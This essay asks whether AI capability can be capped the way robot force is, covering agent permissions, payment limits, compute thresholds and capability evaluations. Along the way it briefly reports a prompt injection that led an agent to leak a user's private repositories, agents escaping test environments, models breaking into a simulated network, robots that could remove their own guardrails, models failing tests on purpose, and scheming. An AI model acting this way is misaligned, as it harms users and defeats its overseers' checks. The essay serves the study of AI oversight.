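Some newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. Such a model can misread the instruction or react to an object that isn't there, and send the robot's arm into someone's workspace. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) concludes that factories can't use these models as unconstrained controllers and must connect them to certified safety mechanisms and emergency stops.

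Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) similarly recommends leaving force control to simpler controllers beneath the model and adding safety functions designed for the particular robot. The company also designs its models to stop work when a person comes near, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory can treat the feature as extra protection, but it has to rely on the force limit set beneath the model.

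The cap holds however clever the model is, provided that every command from the model passes through the cap and the model cannot change its settings. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires roughly this. It bars dangerous changes to safety limits while a machine learns, and it requires control systems to keep a self-modifying machine within its "defined task and movement space" and to withstand foreseeable attacks by outsiders. The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its software.

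Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried a similar arrangement on real robots in *ENPIRE*. AI coding agents ran eight two-armed stations and worked out for themselves how to insert pins and cut zip ties. The agents could rewrite the training code, but not the limits on where and how the arms moved. A robot that crossed a limit failed the task immediately and had to start again. The limits still allowed useful work, and the best results reached a 99% success rate. However, AI agents had helped write the safety limits, with people checking their work, before the researchers fixed them in place. A factory would presumably want a more independent check.

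Engineers can also correct a model's movements instead of just capping them. *VLSA* (2025) describes a layer that checks each movement the model proposes and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe alternative. The layer improved both safety and task performance, partly because robots without it knocked over obstacles that then hid the object they were looking for. But unlike a force cap, the layer needs the locations of the obstacles.

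A robot with good enough hands might get around either method. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab on the safety of AI that acts in the physical world, warn that a robot with access to its own hardware could remove its guardrails. A password on the settings does not help much if the robot can open the panel and rewire the hardware behind it.

### Harm that needs no force

A clever controller can also stay below the force cap and still do harm by choosing the object, place or moment. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand, even though the arm moves just as gently in both cases.

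In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked language models whether a robot should carry out various harmful instructions, and the models accepted one to take away a user's mobility aid. Those models are long out of date, but the example is still useful because the act needs so little force. Sliding a 3 kg walking frame across a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3 takes about 9 N, less than a fifth of what even a Class I arm may exert. A robot could strand someone who needs the frame to stand, without touching them.

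Alt and colleagues say that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. This scope was sensible when controllers were simple. An arm that repeats one task will pick the wrong object or moment only by accident, so capping its force removes much of the danger from its movements. But a controller that can plan, or that follows instructions from someone who wants to hurt a person, can find a gentle movement that causes harm.

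The researchers Penn Engineering quotes draw a similar conclusion. They say that shutting a robot down at predefined limits was often enough in the past, because engineers could anticipate most risks. They now want safety checks at several stages of the system, including some that take account of context. Those checks would themselves need considerable intelligence, so they would be less dependable than a limit on force. The force limit is still worth having, since it prevents crushed hands whatever the controller commands, but it prevents a smaller share of the possible harm as the controller becomes more capable.

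### Permissions in place of force

Most AI agents act through software. The closest equivalent there to a force limit is the principle of least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access it needs for the job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this its first principle for agents. It recommends setting permissions for each task instead of once for the agent, limiting how often an agent can use its tools, and requiring explicit authorisation for anything outside the task.

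In current practice, an agent typically has access to all its tools whether or not the task needs them, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. To summarise the open issues in one project, the assistant needs two read-only tools, but one common kind of access token gives it about 40, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can open. In a reported attack, somebody hid an instruction in a public project, and an agent that read it copied its user's private projects into public view.

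A token that allowed the agent only to read one project would have prevented the attack. But it would not have let the agent repair code, which might be the user's next task. A factory can set a robot's limits for one application and keep them for months, but people value agents largely because they can switch between jobs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes a language model as representing all possible programs at once, which makes it hard to write a fixed list of permissions for the model.

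Developers can at least set finer limits than access to a whole tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes limits on:

- which tools the agent can see
- whether it may use a tool at this step
- the amount, recipient or file involved
- how much data comes back to the model
- what authority it can pass on to another agent

Limits on what an AI can reach are harder to apply to an agent that works through a screen and mouse, because the same click can open a document or delete one.

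Parkinson and colleagues suggest starting an agent with very few permissions and letting it borrow more for a limited time. Borrowing would draw on a budget that refills gradually, and would use up more of it the more permissions the agent already held. A separate program would issue the permissions and enforce the budget, so the limit would not depend on the model being honest or even competent.

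The scheme would forbid some combinations of permissions. For example, an agent that has read untrusted text and seen private data could not also get permission to send information out. Returning a permission would not lift the restriction, because whatever the agent has read may still be in its memory. The rule is sensible because permissions that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Parkinson and colleagues propose the scheme but have not shown how well it works in practice.

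The simpler alternative is to ask a person before granting each extra permission. But users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of such requests, so people may be approving mostly out of habit, and the step may not limit the agent much.

### What a payment limit bounds

Of the limits on what an AI can reach, a spending limit is the most similar to a limit on a robot's force. Money, like force, is measured in units, and a bank can refuse a payment no matter how persuasive the AI agent is.

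Suppose a company gives an agent an account for paying suppliers. The bank rejects any payment above $1,000 and blocks the account once it has paid out $5,000 in 24 hours. The $1,000 limit alone would achieve little, because an agent making one payment every ten seconds could spend $360,000 in an hour. With both limits, a mistaken or hijacked agent can lose at most $5,000 a day from that account, or $15,000 if nobody notices for three days.

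This is a strong guarantee, and it holds whatever the agent might be thinking. But it applies to only one account. A company with fifty such agents could lose $250,000 a day even if none of them malfunctioned.

Mohammadi (2026) simulated this problem in *The Irreversibility Budget* with fifty purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company was willing to have $250,000 at risk in a day. A supplier's price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. Every order was within the $50,000 limit, but together the orders put 2.4 times the acceptable amount at risk on average. The individual limits were enough with ten agents, but with a thousand, the amount at risk was 48 times what the company would accept.

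Robots rarely have this problem, since fifty weak arms seldom press on the same person, but AI agents often react alike. Mohammadi examined records from public agent tests and found that a single planted instruction led, on average, 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action.

To fix this, the simulation had a trusted program keep a shared account of risk outside the agents' control. For each order, the program added 52% of the price to the account, an estimate of how much the company might fail to recover in a bad case, and it refused any order that would take the total above $250,000. The company stayed within its tolerance in all 300 runs. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, individual limits let all of it through, while the shared account let through only $459,000.

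This safety meant that the program accepted only 14% of orders during the rush. It also depended on charging the right amount. When the charges were half what they should have been, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. When attackers passed off final transfers as refundable ones, it did so in 77%. Somebody has to estimate how much of a bad purchase the company will get back, whereas engineers can measure a robot's contact force with a gauge.

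Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which halted the agents once losses reached the company's tolerance. When it detected losses immediately, they exceeded the tolerance by only 3%. When detection was delayed by as long as the rush itself lasted, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If an irreversible act takes no time and monitoring can't affect how often the agent attempts it, more monitoring can't make the act less likely. The result follows almost directly from these assumptions, but they describe an instant bank transfer fairly well.

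The usual answer is a mandatory delay. If the bank holds every payment to a new recipient for a day, the company has time to cancel it. The delay protects the company only if someone checks the payment during that time, so it makes oversight more effective but doesn't replace it.

A payment limit doesn't prevent harm that bypasses the account. The agent could delete the company's records or leak its customer list without spending anything. It could also write a convincing report in favour of a bad $2 million contract, and a manager could then sign the contract and pay for it from another account. The company could require a second manager to approve the contract, but that manager may be reading the same report. An AI that only gives advice still has a lot of reach if people usually do what it recommends.

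### Restrict reach before intelligence?

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes the most direct case for limiting reach first. Luuk, who works in machine learning at the drug company Pfizer, argues against the idea that a very intelligent AI could quickly invent its way to overwhelming technological superiority.

He divides an AI's competence, meaning its ability to produce large effects in the world, into three parts:

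**competence = IKC + KC + C**

Each letter is a score from 0 to 1. I is intelligence, which Luuk defines narrowly as skill at picking ideas that will turn out to be right. K is the knowledge the AI can use. C is control, the set of actions the AI can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access, which is nearly the same as reach. The first term covers discovering something new and acting on it, and the second covers following a known recipe. The third covers having so much authority that neither intelligence nor knowledge is necessary. Luuk's example is a leader of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm.

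An AI with I = 0.9, K = 0.5 and C = 0.2 has a competence of 0.09 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.39. Halving its intelligence lowers this only to 0.345, while halving its control lowers it to 0.195.

The formula can be rewritten as C(1 + K + IK), so control multiplies everything else. Removing intelligence completely can never reduce competence by more than a third, whatever the other scores are. Luuk says the formula is a way of keeping the parts separate and not a calibrated law. It is useful for that, but it can't show that control matters more than intelligence, because that assumption is part of the formula.

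His second argument is about speed. Suppose an AI tests ideas, of which a fraction r are good. With probability β it picks a good one by judgment, and otherwise it picks at random, so its chance of choosing a good idea is β + (1 − β)r. Luuk compares a "superintelligent" agent with β = 0.9 to a "regular" one with β = 0.1. If 5% of ideas are good, their chances are 0.905 and 0.145, so the first agent makes progress about 6.2 times as fast. If half are good, it is only 1.7 times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however hard the problem is.

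The ceiling of nine depends on the values chosen for the two agents. Against an agent with β = 0.009, it would be 100. The bound also assumes that every test takes the same time no matter who runs it, which Luuk calls his strongest assumption. A very intelligent AI might invent faster tests, although it would first need time to check that they worked.

Luuk then simulated both agents searching through 100 real ideas hidden among 900 useless ones, where some ideas became testable only after others had succeeded. A physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. In some versions he added approval gates, which imposed a long wait on ten of the ideas that made the most others testable.

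| Setting | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no gates | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6× |
| Digital, with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8× |
| Physical, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9× |
| Physical, with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5× |

In the digital case, the gates cut the superintelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that gates hold back the more intelligent agent disproportionately, because it wastes so little time elsewhere. That is true of the ratio, but the digital gates delayed the regular agent more, by about 56 units of time compared with 41 for the superintelligent agent. The superintelligent agent with gates still finished well before the regular agent without them.

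The same table can also be read as support for limiting intelligence. In the digital setting, adding gates raises the superintelligent agent's time from 10.5 to 51.5, but replacing that agent with the regular one raises the time to 90.3. The gap is much larger in the physical setting, where adding gates raises the time from 979 to 1,846 and using the regular agent raises it to 8,753.

Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence slows progress in every version, but he argues that if an AI improves itself very quickly, nobody can reduce its intelligence fast enough, so the barriers must already be in place. If it improves slowly, he says, limits on control and knowledge have time to work. This seems right about an AI that is already running, but developers could also decide in advance not to build one that intelligent. He is more persuasive when he repeats Bostrom's objections to stunting and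 adds that a dim AI with too much authority is still dangerous.

All these figures come from a simulation and not from deployed systems. Luuk describes it as an illustration of his framework, and asks other researchers to test the results on real agents. The gates in it also never fail. They delay each agent and then let it through, so the simulation says nothing about how often a real agent would find a way around one. (Real companies also have commercial reasons to remove gates that slow them down.)

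### Where everything is digital

Luuk makes an exception for purely digital settings. Much of his case depends on the physical world being slow, where a new drug takes years of trials no matter who designed it. An AI looking for a weakness in software can run thousands of tests in the time a laboratory needs for one. If it gets past the barriers, it may be able to transfer money or reconfigure a company's servers before anyone responds.

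Luuk's answer is to put "physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or the approval of several people before a critical digital action. This would provide part of the safety of a weak robot arm, because software can't turn a key in a lock, though an AI could still persuade the person who holds the key. Luuk replies that manipulating one person should not be enough if the system requires independent approvals through separate channels.

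A more basic objection is that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw, and a sufficiently capable AI will find it. Luuk concedes that if this is true, limits on control are ultimately futile and the only remaining protection is an AI that doesn't want to misuse its abilities. But he argues that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee success. The AI would have to find the flaw, have the information and access to exploit it, and act before anybody reacts. Whether it can do so depends on the system.

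This is a fair reply to the claim that every barrier must fail, but it gives little reason to trust any given barrier. AI agents got out of test environments in 2026, so exploitable flaws do occur in practice.

Simple barriers should hold up better than complicated ones. A bank's daily limit has relatively few weaknesses for an attacker to exploit, whereas a large company's cloud permissions may involve thousands of settings, and a mistake in one of them could be enough to let an attacker through.

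## Is there a ceiling, or a quantity to cap, as there is with force?

A robot's force limit has a fixed unit, as a payment limit does. Engineers know roughly how many newtons a human hand can withstand, and that number hardly changes. The robot's arm also has a maximum force, which depends on its motors and mass.

To cap an AI model's capability the way a robot's force is capped, developers would need a maximum, a unit and a level of capability that the world can tolerate.

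### The ceiling is far away

Physics limits computation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several limits that would apply even to a machine far more intelligent than people. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. Bremermann's limit caps how fast a given mass can compute, and the Bekenstein bound caps how much information fits into a finite space with finite energy.

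These limits are too far from what current chips do to protect anyone. At room temperature, Landauer's minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies have used, performs roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 700 watts, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would use over 200,000 times the minimum. Bremermann's limit, about 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram, is even further away.

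The difficulty of computing perfect answers doesn't set a useful ceiling either. Playing provably perfect chess would take an impossibly large search, but a program can play extremely well without one. Genewein and colleagues expect that in many other tasks, too, a good approximation needs far less computation than a perfect answer.

But force has no useful ceiling either. Companies build robots that can lift a car, and they could build stronger ones. A robot arm that works beside people is weak because an engineer chose small motors for it. So the lack of a nearby ceiling on intelligence doesn't by itself defeat the analogy.

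The more important difference is that an engineer can work out an arm's maximum force before anyone builds it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover an AI's capabilities after training it, instead of defining them beforehand. Even then, the maximum can rise, because a finished model may do much more with better tools or more time to reason.

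### Does extra intelligence bring less and less?

AI might still level off without anyone limiting it, if each increase in intelligence were harder to achieve than the last. As some evidence of this, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Developers may also run out of good text to train on. And a model that learns mostly from human writing might never form really new concepts. Genewein and colleagues doubt, for example, that a model trained only on the science known before Newton could reason its way to general relativity.

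In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpass people. He objects that this requires very fast growth to continue for a long time, even though good ideas get harder to find and a single slow step can hold up the rest. Genewein and colleagues accept that such growth is a strong assumption and that in nature it usually flattens into an S-shaped curve, but add that nobody knows where the flattening would start.

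Their main reply is that developers can multiply AI researchers much faster than universities can train human ones. They estimate that chips improve by 1.5 times a year for the same money, spending on chips grows by 2.5 times, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplied together, this is roughly a tenfold increase each year in what the world's AI hardware can do. If AI systems became as good as human researchers, a company could run 18 times as many of them at the same cost after little more than a year. (Without the growth in spending, which they concede should strictly be left out, it would take nearly two years.)

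So even if each model stopped improving at about human level, a large group of them might keep improving. Human organisations solve problems that no member could solve alone, and AI systems can copy themselves and share what they learn much faster than people can. It is unclear how well this would work. *AI software progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, summarises a July 2026 report in which Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues that progress could stall because there are limits to how well anyone can divide up research and recombine the results.

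Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to put numbers on the question. He imagines a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers, and asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating anyway. In his model this requires two things:

- **Efficiency.** Each doubling of total research effort must more than double the research that AI systems get done per unit of computation. Otherwise there are never enough automated researchers to pay for the next, harder round of discoveries.
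- **Capability.** AI systems must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Otherwise those tasks hold everything up, however cheap the automated ones become.

Tadepalli estimates each return by dividing one growth rate by another. AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The logarithms are 0.92 and 0.86, so the return for efficiency is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. The return for capability is 3.45, well above it. When he varied all his inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations.

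He warns against reading 49% as a probability, and the inputs are uncertain. One of his four sources for efficiency implies growth of 0.09 a year and another 1.17, which would give returns of about 0.1 and 1.4. The model also leaves out the computation that researchers need for experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck, and the possibility that AI systems become better than people at choosing what to research.

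A plateau is therefore possible, but it would be unwise to rely on one. To protect us, it would also have to come before AI became dangerous, and for some kinds of harm it is probably already too late.

### Counting operations instead of newtons

AI's closest equivalent to the newton is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training compute is a convenient quantity to regulate because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre compares AI chips with enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to make. Chips have an advantage over uranium because manufacturers can build locks into them. A lock could, for example, prevent a chip from connecting to any chip that is not on an approved list, or disable it unless a regulator kept renewing its licence.

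Some laws already set thresholds for training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers who exceed it must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

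Neither law forbids anyone to train a model above its threshold. The thresholds are less like a robot's force limit than like the line between Class I and Class II robots, which determines how much safety work a manufacturer has to do. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that a similar American reporting rule, also at 10²⁶ FLOP, no longer applies because the government revoked the order that contained it.

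Developers can now cross these thresholds quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known AI data centre, in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% of its theoretical speed, it would perform 10²⁵ operations in under five hours, 10²⁶ in about two days and 10²⁷ in less than three weeks.

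Aguirre proposes capping the total computation that goes into a model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed at which a system runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. He calls compute "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk", and accepts that caps this high might still allow an AI powerful enough to disrupt society. The caps are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence.

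The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, has drafted a treaty along similar lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance. People could keep using existing AI systems. Whether rival states would agree is a separate question from whether the cap would work.

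*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why MIRI wants to cap training rather than use. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. Its weights fit into about a terabyte, which anyone can copy, and a government that deleted a dangerous model could hardly prove to its rivals that no copies remained. A cap on training is therefore more like not building a strong robot arm than like restraining the arm once it is built. The difficulty of controlling a trained model is the best reason to use compute as the unit for a cap, despite its faults.

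### A cap that loosens by itself

A fixed limit on training compute, measured in FLOP, allows more capable AI each year because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, whereas a limit of 140 newtons allows the same push today as it did in 2016.

Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. After two years it has halved three times, so a developer needs only an eighth as much. An unchanged cap of 10²⁵ FLOP is then eight times looser, because it allows results that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

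Eight months is close to an older estimate of 8.4 months, which covers language models from 2012 to 2023. More recent estimates mostly imply faster progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60× by giving some levels of capability more weight than others. The median across the levels is 16× per year, and the author expects about 20× for the coming year.

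The table shows how each rate would affect a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. The first row's rate, which Tadepalli calculates from an experimental study, counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | What the cap buys after two years, in FLOP at the starting efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 7.7 years | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
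| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 12 months | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10²⁷ |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 2.1 months | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| MIRI, headline figure | 60-fold | 2 months | 3.6 × 10²⁸ |

By Ho's best guess, a model trained two years from now just below the European threshold could match one that would need 10²⁷ FLOP today, which is Aguirre's proposed maximum. To keep a cap equally strict, regulators would have to cut it to a hundredth of its original value over those two years.

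Chips are also getting cheaper, and Epoch AI finds that their performance per dollar grows by 49% a year. Combined with a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, this makes a given capability about 15 times cheaper each year, so a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $450,000 in two years. Many more people could then afford a training run that breaks the rules.

These estimates are not very reliable. A common method, used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is to find successive models that each reached a given capability level with less compute than any earlier model, then fit a line through them. There are often only a few such models. Ho says this has occasionally produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain in a year. He also says one of his own papers may have overestimated the growth rate by up to a factor of nine because it assumed all companies had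 equally good software.

A cap on training compute may also slow the algorithmic progress that would weaken it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measured to two innovations that help more at larger scales. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the basis of today's language models. According to Ho's account of the study, the modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore result from larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that, in an extreme case of this kind, capabilities would eventually stagnate once training compute stopped growing.

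If that is right, the first row of the table may be more accurate for a world with a strict cap. I would not rely on this much, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and the study extrapolated the results to 10²³.

Ho also points out that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which he attributes mainly to better data. A cap would also not stop someone from inventing another design as good as the transformer.

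Barnett concludes that a compute cap would last no more than a few months unless research is restricted too. Without those restrictions, regulators would have to keep lowering the permitted size of a training run and monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model, capping compute would no longer be feasible. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method.

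Tadepalli suggests slowing efficiency gains directly. In his model, keeping the return on efficiency at or below 1 rules out a self-sustaining acceleration however fast capability grows. At his central estimate, this means lowering the return by only about 6%, but it is hard to see how a regulator would do even that. Efficiency gains come from ideas that can be described in a short paper, and companies want them because they save money. Force limits on robots never required restricting research into lighter motors.

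### Doing more below the cap

A developer can also keep training compute low and use more compute while the model runs, for example by having it reason for longer or produce a hundred answers and pick the best. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it uses more compute while running. None of the three threshold schemes he compares, from the EU, the United States and the UK, imposes any duty based on the compute a model uses while running.

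Getting round a cap this way takes extra computation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a popular model in which running compute substitutes for training compute one for one. If that held over a hundredfold range, an AI model with a hundredth of the training compute would need a hundred times as much computation for every answer. Genewein and colleagues add that today's AI models soon stop improving when given more time to think. The extra computation would matter to a company that answers millions of questions a day, but much less to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

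Distillation is another way to save training compute. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student doesn't have to learn everything from raw data. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. A threshold that counted only the student's training would miss most of the computation behind its abilities. A worldwide cap would limit the teacher too, but would not remove existing large models.

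Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so someone could add a dangerous skill to a permitted model without coming near a compute threshold.

Finally, a cap on each model does not limit how many copies work together. Aguirre's speed limit is meant to do so by covering a whole system of connected models, but it is high. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At the limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a system could produce 500 million tokens a second, enough for ten million copies that each write 50 tokens a second. Separate systems could also cooperate by exchanging ordinary messages, and a regulator would have to decide when they count as one system, as with the fifty purchasing agents.

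### Testing for the ability itself

Because compute is only a proxy, it would be better to measure capability directly, and researchers have tried to find a unit for it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, according to Tadepalli. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared.

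Measures of general capability, such as Epoch AI's index, are useful for following progress but poor for setting a safety limit. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, the order was reversed, with Fable at 167 and Astra at 164. Two models with equal scores may have quite different abilities, whereas two robots that each press with 140 N press equally hard on anything. Nobody can tell from either score whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

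Developers who want to show that a model is safe therefore test for particular dangerous abilities. They may present the results in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a certain use. An inability argument within a safety case is like arguing that a robot is safe because its arm is weak, since it claims that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried.

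Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. The harm in question was "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has a simple structure:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, an AI would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these.
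3. So the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise the company for stating its argument clearly and publishing its tests, but find that the argument's first step is not established. They point to accidents that needed no stealth. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, the damage came from privileged access and a failure of ordinary checks.

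The reviewers also could not tell what counted as severe harm in the safety case, or whether "the model" included the tools and memory that employees might connect to it. Robot engineers face a similar question about what to include, because the safety of a robot arm depends partly on the tool attached to it.

An inability argument also goes out of date. It relies partly on the model lacking awareness of its situation, but that awareness makes a model more useful, so the developer is working to increase it. The reviewers want safety cases to state how long they remain valid and what would invalidate them. A robot's contact measurements also go out of date, but the manufacturer is not usually trying to increase the force with which the same arm hits.

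A more basic weakness is that tests can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Testers can run an arm's motors at full power and measure the resulting force. When a model fails a test, it might have passed with a better prompt or a longer attempt, or it might have recognised the test and failed on purpose.

Tests also come after training, when the dangerous model may already exist. A regulator can check training compute beforehand, but compute is only loosely related to danger. It is therefore a sensible way to decide which models need careful testing. Ansari recommends roughly this when he calls thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that isn't sufficient on its own.

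### A tolerance that moves

A regulator could not decide where to cap AI capability from a measure of capability alone, even a perfect one, because the damage an AI can do depends on the defences it meets. A push of 300 N on a hand, by contrast, does about the same damage in any factory.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers should not be able to forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computation. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of strength doubles the work of breaking a key, so a drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion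 times easier.

The attack harmed nobody because no one was using HAWK yet. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. If banks had already relied on HAWK, the same 60 hours of work could have been very damaging, even though the model's capability would have been identical.

A test by AISI shows how suddenly a defence can fail. In December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network was well secured and had no planted weakness. But the models' safeguards were off, a setup error had given them some extra access at the start, and no one was actively defending the network. A real company with staff watching for intruders might have stopped them.

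An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. It scores 162 on Epoch AI's index, only four points below GPT-6 Astra, a gap equal to a little over three months of progress at the recent rate. The comparison is rough because the index does not measure hacking in particular. Still, a regulator who watched only general capability would have seen a small increase, while the network's defences went from holding every time to failing every time. With force, pressing slightly harder usually hurts only slightly more.

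Cost is no better a guide to harm. The HAWK attack cost about 600 times as much as a typical break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra, but its main effect was to keep a flawed standard out of use. A gradually lowered cap on user spending would have blocked the HAWK research long before it blocked the break-ins.

Defences can improve as well. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Once administrators install repairs like these, a model that could have exploited the flaws becomes less dangerous, even though the model itself has not changed. Genewein and colleagues also expect both attackers and defenders to use far more AI as it gets cheaper, so it is hard to predict whether the tolerance will rise or fall.

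The right limit probably changes more slowly in biology. People can't quickly upgrade their immune systems, and a new vaccine takes months at best to develop and distribute. A limit on what a model knows about making viruses more dangerous could therefore stay in place for years, rather like a force limit. A limit on hacking ability would need frequent revision, and the right level for a bank with its own security team would be too high for a small hospital running old software.

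## How much usefulness does a limit cost?

A limit strict enough to protect the most vulnerable people somewhat reduces usefulness everywhere else. For example, when robot engineers don't know which part of the body an arm might hit, they have to set the arm's speed for the most sensitive part, but they can at least calculate how much usefulness they lose.

### The price of a slow arm

Zanella and colleagues did the calculation for a Franka Emika arm with no tool or load. The arm can travel at 2.21 m/s on average if an engineer knows its posture and knows that it can only hit a hand that is free to move. The less the engineer knows, the slower the arm has to go. The speeds below follow from the percentages Zanella and colleagues give, and each row adds an assumption to the row above.

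| What the engineer assumes | Fastest speed near a hand (m/s) | Fastest speed near a chest (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Free impact, accurate effective mass | 2.21 | 1.55 |
| ISO's simpler estimate of the mass | 1.99 | 0.88 |
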